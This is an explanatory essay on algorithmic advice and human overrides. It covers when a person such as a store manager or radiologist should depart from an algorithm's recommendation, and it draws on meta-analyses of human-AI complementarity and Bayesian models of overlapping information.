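# Designing algorithmic advice that people follow by default and adapt when appropriate

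## Why people are given the last word over an algorithm

Algorithmic advice is a prediction or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person, who then makes the decision. Typically, this might be a store manager ordering bread for Saturday. The shop's replenishment software proposes 200 rolls based on past sales. The manager knows that the town will close the street outside for a fair that day, which nobody has entered in the system. She may order 200 rolls or any other number, and the bakery delivers what she orders.

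In several fields, an algorithm makes a recommendation and a person can override it before making the final decision. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* analyses records from an upmarket European chain, where staff changed about one in five of the system's proposals for perishable goods. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov describe demand forecasters adjusting what software extrapolates from past data to allow for interruptions or a competitor's actions. The stakes can be much higher. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) point to pretrial officers in the United States, who set bail after seeing a risk assessment, and to doctors and hiring managers who work with comparable tools.

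### Reasons for the arrangement

Algorithms often predict better than people do, so it is not obvious that the person should decide. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces that finding to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl and cites later work in which even simple linear models beat individual experts. A supermarket that cared only about average accuracy might send the software's order straight to the bakery.

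The main argument for keeping the manager involved is that they may have private information, which is anything with predictive value that the manager knows and the algorithm does not take into account. The fair counts, and so does a fact in the company's own database that the model does not use. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* gives a less obvious example, of store managers who seem to have improved on automated order advice by allowing for the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves bring, both of which the system ignored.

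People are also given the last word for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. Professionals may also insist on the last word. Clinicians interviewed by Hassan and colleagues saw the ability to override an AI recommendation as a safety feature they would not give up, according to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

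The reason for giving a person the last word affects how to judge the results. Where the law requires a human decision, advice is worthwhile if the person decides better with it than without it, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. Where an organisation could automate the decision, it has reason to keep a person only if the person adds something. The standard is then complementarity, which means that the person and the algorithm together do better than either does alone. Complementarity is much harder to achieve than augmentation.

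### Measuring how far people move

An override, or deviation, is a final decision that differs from what the algorithm recommended. For a yes-or-no choice there is nothing more to record. With quantities an override can be large or small, so researchers measure the weight on the algorithm, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the algorithm's:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

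Suppose the manager expects to sell 260 rolls, then sees the proposal of 200 and orders 230. Her weight on the algorithm is (230 − 260) ÷ (200 − 260), or 0.5, because she moved halfway from her estimate to the proposal. The weight would be 0 if she had stuck to 260 and 1 if she had ordered 200. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, since the denominator is then zero. It can also give a value below 0, when someone moves away from the advice, or above 1, when someone overshoots it. Logg and colleagues count these as 0 and 1 respectively.

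The formula requires an estimate made before the person sees the advice, which most workplaces never record. In the judge-advisor experiment, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a second estimate. Researchers first used the design to study advice from other people, and found that judges adjusted their estimates too little. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, a judge who wants accuracy should generally average the two opinions, which means a weight of 0.5, but judges typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice.

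Logg and colleagues used the same design to test whether people resist advice from algorithms more than advice from other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was one pound off the correct weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people.

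### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Logg and colleagues called this preference "algorithm appreciation." They found it again in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

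Algorithm aversion is the contrary tendency, and the term goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecast and a human one, either their own or another participant's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they were less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more tolerant of mistakes by people. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human forecast, so the study does not show a general distrust of algorithms, though later writers often cite it as proof of one. The two results are compatible, since people seem fairly ready to take an algorithm's advice until they see it fail, or until it competes with a judgement of their own that they trust.

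### Two ways to go wrong

Neither result shows whether people trust algorithms too much or too little, because that depends on whether the particular advice they receive is good. Urging people to trust an algorithm more in general makes them less likely to reject good advice but more likely to follow bad advice.

Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The manager cannot tell which are which and follows a fixed share of them.

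| Share of recommendations followed | Wrong ones followed | Right ones rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 75% | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

More trust lowers her total errors here, since the algorithm is usually right. But this manager does best by following every recommendation, and then the shop gains nothing from asking her. To beat the algorithm, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Suppose she rejects 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of the 80 right ones. She then makes 12 errors, where the algorithm alone would make 20. If a training course persuades her to trust the algorithm more, and she halves both kinds of override, her errors rise to 16.

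So the manager's overall trust in the algorithm matters less than whether she overrides it in the right cases. People find this hard. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, they tend to give the algorithm the same weight in every case (constant weighting), whether or not they have useful private information.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people with the last word over an AI were more accurate than the AI in one task and less accurate in another. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, then gave their own answer. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73 percent) were the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. In classifying images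 of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. The bird classifiers corrected 17 more mistakes per 100 images than they introduced, while the review readers introduced 4 more mistakes per 100 reviews than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, but this is a hypothesis that the experiment did not test separately.

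### How often the combination beats both

Combinations that outperform both the person and the algorithm, like the bird classifiers, are in the minority. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 count by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm. People with the algorithm did best in 16 of them, or 30 percent. The count doesn't show how large their advantage was in those 16, or how far they fell short in the other 37.

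The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It bears closely on the value of the last word because in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, measured in Hedges' *g* (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples). They scored 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The advice helped people, but on average an organisation would have done better still by using only the better of the two.

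That average hides large differences between experiments, much of which are explained by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), although people still did much better with the AI's help than without it. The kind of task also mattered. Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19), but this could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task is better established. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

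Most of those experiments predate current AI models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI only, with an almost entirely new set of studies, and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse by 0.35. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results than the rest. The 2024 analysis had too few cases to establish this link, and it remains exploratory.

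The newer figures should be treated with some caution because AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and people checked 30 papers at each step. The collection also excludes simple predictive models, such as those that forecast bread sales, and combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. The 2024 analysis is therefore more relevant to a store manager. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research agree on the direction of both effects, which makes it less likely that either effect is due to which studies were included.

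Reviews of medical AI can seem more positive, partly because they use a different standard. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published up to October 2025 and finds that most report benefits for human-AI teams, but that the studies define effectiveness inconsistently and seldom measure patient outcomes. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, separates the two standards. It found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

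A serious objection to treating these results as a verdict on human judgement is that participants typically had little chance to learn where the algorithm goes wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see what participants had been able to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave participants feedback on outcomes. There, the human and algorithm together tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), whereas elsewhere they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17). The evidence for this difference is tentative, and because no study varied feedback experimentally, something else about those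 10 papers may explain it.

The moderators in the 2024 analysis cover the task, the type of AI and the kind of participant, but they also leave out whether participants knew something that the algorithm did not, as the manager does about her fair. In the hotel and bird tasks, people judged the same item as the AI, so any advantage they had came from skill at reading it. An average over experiments like these gives little indication of what the last word is worth to someone who has a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks.

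## When departing from the advice is justified

A manager who knows about a street fair has good reason to depart from the software's proposal of 200 rolls. How far she should depart depends on how well she can judge the fair's effect on sales. Probability theory gives an exact answer for an ideal user, who knows how reliable the software and her own information are and combines them in the best way. Real managers don't decide like this, but we can use the ideal user's decisions to work out how useful a fact like the fair is and which overrides are mistakes.

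### How far to adjust a forecast

Let v be the best prediction minus the algorithm's. If the software proposes 200 rolls and someone who knew everything relevant would predict 230, v is 30. Assume that v has variance a and averages zero over many Saturdays. If its average were not zero, the shop could correct the software by a fixed amount. The manager has only an impression of v, which equals v plus an error. The error averages zero, has variance b and is unrelated to v.

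Suppose she adjusts the proposal by a fraction k of the gap she perceives. She leaves a share 1 − k of the true gap uncorrected and brings in a share k of her own error. Her mean squared error, measured from the best prediction, is

(1 − k)² × a + k² × b

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − k)a + 2kb, equals zero, so the best fraction is

k = a ÷ (a + b)

If v and her error both have a standard deviation of 10 rolls, both variances are 100 and she should adjust by half of what she perceives. Her mean squared error is then 50, compared with 100 if she always follows the software. Adjusting by the full amount she perceives also gives 100, because she replaces the software's error with an equally large one of her own.

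If her error has a standard deviation of 20, b rises to 400 and the best fraction falls to a fifth. Adjusting by that fraction gives a mean squared error of 80, compared with 100 for following the software blindly, so her knowledge still helps a little. Acting on it in full gives 400. Those full overrides do harm because they are too large, even though she would be right about the direction of the gap about 65 percent of the time if the gap and her error both follow bell curves.

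Any adjustment smaller than twice the ideal one is better than following the software exactly. If the ideal fraction is a fifth, for example, any fraction below two fifths helps. A manager who is unsure how good her information is should therefore err toward a smaller adjustment.

If the manager's first estimate is the proposal plus the gap she perceives, the ideal weight on the algorithm is b ÷ (a + b), or 0.5 and 0.8 in the two examples. In practice, a first estimate reflects more than private information. She may expect to sell 260 rolls partly because of the fair and partly because she misremembers last month's sales, which the software has on record. Only the fair is a reason to depart from the proposal. She will do better to estimate how many extra rolls she will sell because of the fair than to compare the proposal with what she would have ordered herself.

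### Why following the algorithm is a sensible default

Adjusting by a fixed fraction is the best rule when v and the error both follow bell curves. Private information often doesn't follow a bell curve, because on most Saturdays nothing unusual happens and the manager knows nothing that the software lacks.

Suppose v is 0 on 90 percent of Saturdays, +50 on 5 percent and −50 on the other 5 percent, and the manager perceives it with an error whose standard deviation is 10. One Saturday she perceives a gap of 30. That requires an error of three standard deviations if v is 0 but only two if v is +50, and the smaller error is about 12 times as likely. But v is 0 on 18 times as many Saturdays as it is +50, so the chance that it is +50 this time is 12 ÷ (12 + 18), or 40 percent. Her best adjustment is 40 percent of 50, about 20 rolls.

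The same calculation for a perceived gap of 20 gives an adjustment of about 0.2 rolls, which is to say none. For a perceived gap of 40 it gives 49.5. The ideal user follows the software almost exactly when her impression is weak and departs from it almost completely when her impression is strong, with a narrow range in between. Here is how that compares with simpler rules:

| Rule | Mean squared error |
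|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 250 |
| Always adjust by the full perceived gap | 100 |
| Always adjust by the best fixed fraction (five sevenths) | 71 |
| Follow the software unless the perceived gap exceeds 30, then adjust in full | 17 |
| Ideal adjustment | 9 |

The fixed fraction is the best version of constant weighting, but it still performs badly because the manager makes needless changes on ordinary days and changes too little on unusual ones. A crude default with a threshold achieves most of the ideal user's gain, and the manager can apply it without calculation.

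The threshold for departing from the advice should rise as useful private information becomes rarer or harder to judge. If unusual days make up 1 percent of Saturdays rather than 10 percent, a perceived gap of 30 rolls justifies an adjustment of only about 3 rolls, down from 20. If unusual days still make up 10 percent but the standard deviation of her error is 25 rolls, even a perceived gap of 40 justifies an adjustment of only about 8.

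All this assumes the software handles ordinary days well. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) examines that assumption for a related rule, in which a person follows the algorithm unless its output breaches a limit, and then uses the limit instead. In the paper's example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of fuel. The station manager thinks she can charge at most $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she sets the price at $5.00.

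Chen and colleagues show that a person's limit on an algorithm's decisions usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grow and the limit stays the same. They then analyse three problems that more data does not fix. The algorithm may lack knowledge of the market, such as competitors' prices. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as price rises. Or its data may contain errors. In each case, a simple rule of thumb can improve the result, such as matching a competitor's price or remembering which past price earned the most. These results are proofs about linear regression under stated conditions, so they do not show how often real software has such faults.

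### Yes-or-no decisions

When the question is whether a patient has a disease, there is no quantity to adjust by a fraction, and the ideal user works with odds instead. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratios, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

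final log odds = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio of the person's evidence + log likelihood ratio of the algorithm's evidence, given the person's

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this form as the standard for judging radiologists who receive an algorithm's assessment. The user can drop the words "given the person's" only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. This means that among patients who have the disease, and separately among those who do not, the algorithm's output must give no clue to what the doctor has noticed. The doctor and the algorithm may still agree often, because both respond to the disease.

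Suppose an algorithm puts the chance of disease at 20 percent and advises against treatment, but the doctor notices an independent sign that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The sign raises the odds of disease from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 percent. If a needless treatment and a missed case are equally bad, the doctor should treat whenever the odds exceed 1, so she is justified in overriding the algorithm. If the sign were only three times as common, the odds would be 0.75, and she should follow the algorithm.

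Overriding advice not to treat is justified when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a needless treatment divided by the harm of a missed case. If a needless treatment does three times as much harm as a missed case, the odds must exceed 3 to 1. A doctor who starts from odds of 1 to 4 therefore needs a sign with a likelihood ratio above 12 before she overrides the advice. Two doctors with the same evidence can reach different decisions without either reasoning incorrectly if they weigh the harms differently.

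Two independent sources of evidence can together change a decision that neither would change alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1 percent of patients. The doctor and the algorithm each flag 70 percent of true cases and 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83.1 percent.

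### Counting the same evidence twice

That calculation goes wrong if both flags come from the same blood test. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 9 brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. The doctor then sees that an algorithm also rates the patient as high risk, so she multiplies by 9 again and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the algorithm relied only on the test she had already read, its rating adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 50 percent.

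The person and the algorithm usually share only some of their evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of separate clues, some of which the person sees and some of which the algorithm uses. They define information overlap, written λ, as the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when everything in the advice is new to the person, to 1, when nothing is.

For yes-or-no questions, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group of researchers, works out how an ideal user allows for overlap. If the prior odds are even and the person and the algorithm are equally capable, each one's log likelihood ratio should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the overlap. With no overlap, both count in full, as in the rare-disease example. With an overlap of 0.5, each counts for two thirds.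 With complete overlap, each counts for half, so two copies of the same test add up to one test.

An ideal user who knows which clues they share with the algorithm can do even better by counting each clue once instead of discounting both totals. If the person and the algorithm are equally capable and share half their clues, itemised advice gives the person 50 percent more evidence than they had alone. In the numerical version of the model, a bare estimate from the same algorithm adds the equivalent of only 33 percent more evidence, even if the person discounts it correctly.

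### What the algorithm adds, and what misuse costs

An algorithm's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person. Amin and colleagues instead measure the marginal value of the algorithm's information, which is how much an ideal user's error falls when she has the advice as well as her own evidence. This value can be close to zero for a very accurate algorithm that reads the same X-ray as an expert. It can also be larger than the value of the algorithm's information on its own, as in the rare-disease example.

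People also misuse advice, and Amin and colleagues show that for squared error and some other measures the two effects separate exactly:

reduction in error = marginal value of the information − penalty for misuse

For squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the ideal user's. The formula also applies to the bread manager, whose default is the software and whose extra information is her own perception. When her error had a standard deviation of 20, the best use of her perception lowered the mean squared error from 100 to 80, a marginal value of 20. If she adjusts in full instead of by a fifth, the penalty is 320. The net effect is 20 − 320 = −300, which matches the rise in mean squared error from 100 to 400.

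An organisation can use its records to estimate the marginal value of new information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, do this by fitting one model that predicts outcomes from existing decisions and another that also uses the new information. The difference between the best payoffs the two models allow is the most that anyone could gain from the new information, however they reason. In their experiment, algorithms with more of this complementary information improved people's decisions more.

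A shop could also use this method to check whether its manager's overrides are likely to help. It would record her estimates before she sees the proposals, then test whether adding them to the proposals predicts sales any better. If not, the shop has little to gain from her overrides. The test could still miss a fact that matters only twice a year, because a year's records would contain only two examples of it.

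Advice cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse on average, because she can ignore it and changes her decision only when the change improves the expected result. Agarwal and colleagues show that advice also cannot hurt, on average, a user whose only fault is giving it too little weight. If such a user interprets the advice correctly but gives it half the weight she should, her log odds end up between her original log odds and the ideal user's. She therefore misses some gains, but she changes her decision only when the ideal user would change it too.

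A person who double counts can make worse decisions with the algorithm than without it. Suppose the doctor with the blood test should treat only if the probability of disease is above 75 percent. Without the algorithm, she estimates 50 percent and correctly doesn't treat. With it, she counts the blood test twice, reaches 90 percent and treats, though she has learned nothing new. Agarwal and colleagues find that professional radiologists make this kind of error.

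Even for people who reason perfectly, the guarantee holds only by their own standards. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, shows that a more informative algorithm can lead to worse decisions by its provider's standards when the user has different goals. For example, a bank might want to lend only to people with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying, while its loan officer, who works on commission, approves anyone above 70 percent. If a crude algorithm rates every applicant at 65 percent, the officer approves nobody. If a better one splits them into equal groups at 80 and 50 percent, he approves the 80 percent group, and the bank makes loans it did not want.

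### How overlap changes the result

Amin and colleagues work out what happens when someone double counts consistently, for numerical forecasts. The person knows how precise each source is (precision is one divided by the variance) and weights each accordingly, but treats them as independent. Take a case in which her prior knowledge and her own evidence each have a precision of 1. Alone, her mean squared error is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. With advice of precision g, it is

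1 ÷ (2 + g) + 2λg ÷ (2 + g)²

The first term is the error she would have if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the cost of overlap. Three patterns follow, depending on how large the overlap is:

| Information overlap | Person alone does best | Person with algorithm does best | Algorithm alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.4) | Never | g below 1.71 | g above 1.71 |
| Intermediate (0.6) | g below 0.4 | g from 0.4 to 1.21 | g above 1.21 |
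| High (0.8) | g below 1 | Never | g above 1 |

Even a weak algorithm helps a person when the overlap is below one half, because most of what it contributes is new to her. At an overlap of 0.4, an algorithm as precise as her own evidence cuts her error from 0.5 to 0.42. An ideal user would cut it to 0.41, so double counting adds very little to her error.

When the overlap is above one half, a weak algorithm's advice mostly duplicates what she knows. Counting that information again hurts her more than the little new information helps, so she is better off not seeing the advice until the algorithm is good enough. When the overlap is above 0.75 in this example, the advice could help her only once the algorithm alone is already more accurate than she is. The damage from a weak algorithm is fairly modest in this model, though. At an overlap of 0.8, an algorithm half as precise as her evidence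 raises her error from 0.5 to 0.528, or about 6 percent.

The pattern at high overlap depends on the details of the task. In the yes-or-no version with even prior odds, Kong and colleagues find that for any overlap below 1 there is a range in which the person with the algorithm does best, and that this range shrinks as the overlap grows.

### Whether automation eventually wins

In every row of the table, a good enough algorithm does best alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually become unavoidable if algorithms keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. An ideal user would never do worse than the algorithm, so the only reason to automate in their model is human error.

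The conclusion relies on holding the overlap fixed while the algorithm improves. Amin and colleagues defend this by showing that when an algorithm draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share that the person already has stays roughly the same. But if that share stays fixed as the total grows, the algorithm has more and more of the person's evidence. At an overlap of 0.4, the algorithm overtakes the pair at a precision of 1.71, when it already has 68 percent of her evidence (0.4 × 1.71). At a precision of 2.5 it would have all of it, and even an ideal user would have nothing to add.

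Their own formula shows what happens if it cannot get that far. Let h be the precision of the person's evidence, g the algorithm's, p that of the prior knowledge and s that of the evidence they share. The algorithm alone beats the person who double counts when

2s(p + g) > h(p + h + g)

If s is no more than half of h, the left side is at most h(p + g), which is always smaller than the right side. So if the algorithm lacks at least half of what the person knows, using it alone is never the better choice, however good it becomes. If it shares only slightly more than half, it must be much more precise than the person to be the better choice. In the example above, an algorithm that shares 60 percent of her evidence must be four times as precise as she is, and one that shares 55 percent must be nine times as precise.

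Amin and colleagues allow for clues that an algorithm cannot use, such as some physical observations of a patient, and note that new sensors or data sources would change how much the person's information overlaps with the algorithm's. Whether automation is the better choice therefore depends on which facts reach the algorithm as well as on how people reason. Automation is likely to be better when the person and the algorithm work from the same scan, but it may not be when much of the person's contribution comes from talking to the patient.

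This protection disappears if the person also gives the advice far too little weight. The yes-or-no model of Kong and colleagues includes a trust factor, which multiplies the weight the algorithm's evidence would otherwise get. At a trust factor of 1, the same condition about half the person's evidence applies. Below 0.5, a strong enough algorithm does better alone, even if the person's evidence is entirely different from its own, because she too often follows her own weaker evidence instead of the advice.

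Kong and colleagues estimate the trust factor from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older AI models. The trust factor was 0.285, and the overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b. Because the overlap was so low, double counting could do little harm, and the main loss came from ignoring good advice. People working with GPT-4o were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for the model alone. With the weaker Llama model, people scored 79.5 percent and the model alone 78.7 percent, a difference too small to show which did better.

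Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for settling disagreements between a person and the model, based on the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on the question. For GPT-4o, the rule raised the score from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, still slightly below the model alone. That fits the task, since an exam question gives both the person and the model all the relevant facts. For Llama, the rule scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the real participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' ability to read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule left out.

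## How people combine advice with their own information

People tend to settle on a figure between their own estimate and the algorithm's, moving about the same share of the way each time. An ideal user would instead vary her adjustment with the strength of her evidence.

### The same weight in every case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe this habit, constant weighting, as a weighted average:

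final estimate = w × algorithm's estimate + (1 − w) × own estimate

The weight w can differ from person to person, but each person uses the same w for every prediction. A manager with a w of 0.5 predicts the midpoint between their own estimate and the software's, on the Saturday of the street fair and on all other Saturdays.

To test for constant weighting, Balakrishnan and colleagues had participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. Demand depended on two features of the product, A and B:

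demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm used only A, so B was the participant's private information. For a product with A = 50, the algorithm predicts 131 + 1.6 × 50 = 211. Suppose a participant's own estimate is always 10 too low, and she always averages it with the algorithm's prediction. The table shows how she does when B is small and when it is large. The last row is for someone who starts from the algorithm's prediction and adds only her estimate of B's effect, using 0.7 per unit instead of the correct 0.75.

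| | B = 8 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 217 | 286 |
| Algorithm alone | 211 (6 off) | 211 (75 off) |
| Participant alone | 207 (10 off) | 276 (10 off) |
| Splitting the difference | 209 (8 off) | 243.5 (42.5 off) |
| Algorithm plus 0.7 × B | 216.6 (0.4 off) | 281 (5 off) |

The participant would do better to accept the algorithm's prediction when B is 8, and far better to ignore it when B is 100. Averaging the prediction with her own estimate is wrong for both products, and no other constant weight would suit both. If she chose the better estimate for each product, her errors would be 6 and 10.

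Even then she would do worse than the person in the last row, because the best answer is higher than both her own estimate and the algorithm's, and no weight between 0 and 1 can reach it. She would need a weight of 2.5 when B is 8, which means moving well past the algorithm's prediction, and a weight slightly below zero when B is 100, which means moving away from it.

The best answer lies between the two estimates only if she overshoots, meaning her own estimate errs in the direction her private information points. It lies outside them if B should raise the forecast and her estimate is too low, or if B should lower it and her estimate is too high. This happens for half of all products when her errors are as likely to be high as low whatever the value of B.

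A little algebra shows why averaging works so badly here. Her own estimate is 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B plus an error. Averaging it with the algorithm's 131 + 1.6A gives

131 + 1.6A + 0.375B + half her error

Averaging halves her error, which is why it is good advice for two people who know the same things. But it also halves the effect of B, which only she knew about. She loses 3 units from this when B is 8, and 37.5 when B is 100.

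### What the demand experiment can show

According to the 2022 draft of the paper, 359 people took part. As Balakrishnan and colleagues had predicted, participants tended to give the algorithm's advice a constant weight, which raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

Because this artificial task uses a known equation, the researchers know the best answer for every product and can work out how much of each departure from the advice B justifies. In a real shop, a manager who departs from the software's advice might know something relevant or might be wrong, and one day of poor sales isn't enough to tell which.

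The size of the effect is much less informative than its direction, because the size depends on numbers the researchers chose, above all how strongly B affects demand and how much B varies between products. If B had hardly mattered, a constant weight would have made the participants' decisions only slightly worse. The participants also received their private information as a number, which leaves out much of what makes such information hard to use at work. The bread manager has to notice the fair, remember it when she places the order and guess how many more people will come. Years in the same shop might make her knowledge better than a participant's, but it might also be worse, since she has no list of relevant features to consult.

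Constant weighting could also be a sensible hedge when people don't know what information the algorithm uses. Suppose a participant thinks there is an even chance that the algorithm has already taken B into account. If it has, she should add nothing to its prediction, and if it hasn't, she should add 0.75B. She minimises her expected squared error by adding half of that, 0.375B, which is the same amount that remains when she averages the algorithm's prediction with her own.

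This defence is only partly convincing, because the prediction itself is evidence of whether the algorithm used B. When B is 100, an algorithm that used B would predict 286, close to the participant's own 276. A prediction of 211 is good evidence that the algorithm has missed something, so she should give it less weight instead of keeping the weight the same. Still, uncertainty about the inputs probably explains part of the problem, since telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced their errors in a second experiment.

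### An experiment with radiologists

The demand task gives the participant one piece of information that the algorithm lacks. In many professional settings, the person and the algorithm also have much of the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues studied such a setting with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. About 60 percent of the radiologists had used AI tools for radiology before.

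The algorithm was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each of several abnormalities from the image alone. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change how they interpret an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely explanation, and if not, cancer becomes more likely.

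The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether they also saw the algorithm's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history, which made four conditions:

| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| No AI predictions | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| AI predictions | X-ray and AI | X-ray, history and AI |

For each abnormality, the radiologist stated a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

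Agarwal and colleagues had each radiologist work in all four conditions, because radiologists differ widely in skill and comparing separate groups with and without the algorithm would have needed a very large sample. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 different patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to forget what they had seen. A further 35 read 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it. The last two groups show how the same radiologist's view of the same patient changes with advice.

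Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test to compare a diagnosis with, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to assess every patient from the X-ray and clinical history. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50 percent. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which is probably better than one radiologist's opinion but could still be wrong.

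By this standard, the algorithm was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, so a randomly chosen patient with an abnormality had an 85 percent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A statistical combination of the algorithm's prediction and a radiologist's assessment reached 0.88. The radiologists' assessments therefore contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked, and a radiologist who combined the two ideally could have been more accurate than the algorithm alone.

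The algorithm's lead over the radiologists depends on whose assessments are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' assessments instead of the specialists', the algorithm beat only 43 to 48 percent of the radiologists. Combining the algorithm's and radiologists' assessments still outperformed the algorithm alone, so the case for using both does not depend on using the specialists as the standard.

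### What the two kinds of information did

When the radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions, the probabilities they stated were about 18 percent closer to those predictions. But their assessments were, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict and took about 4 percent longer.

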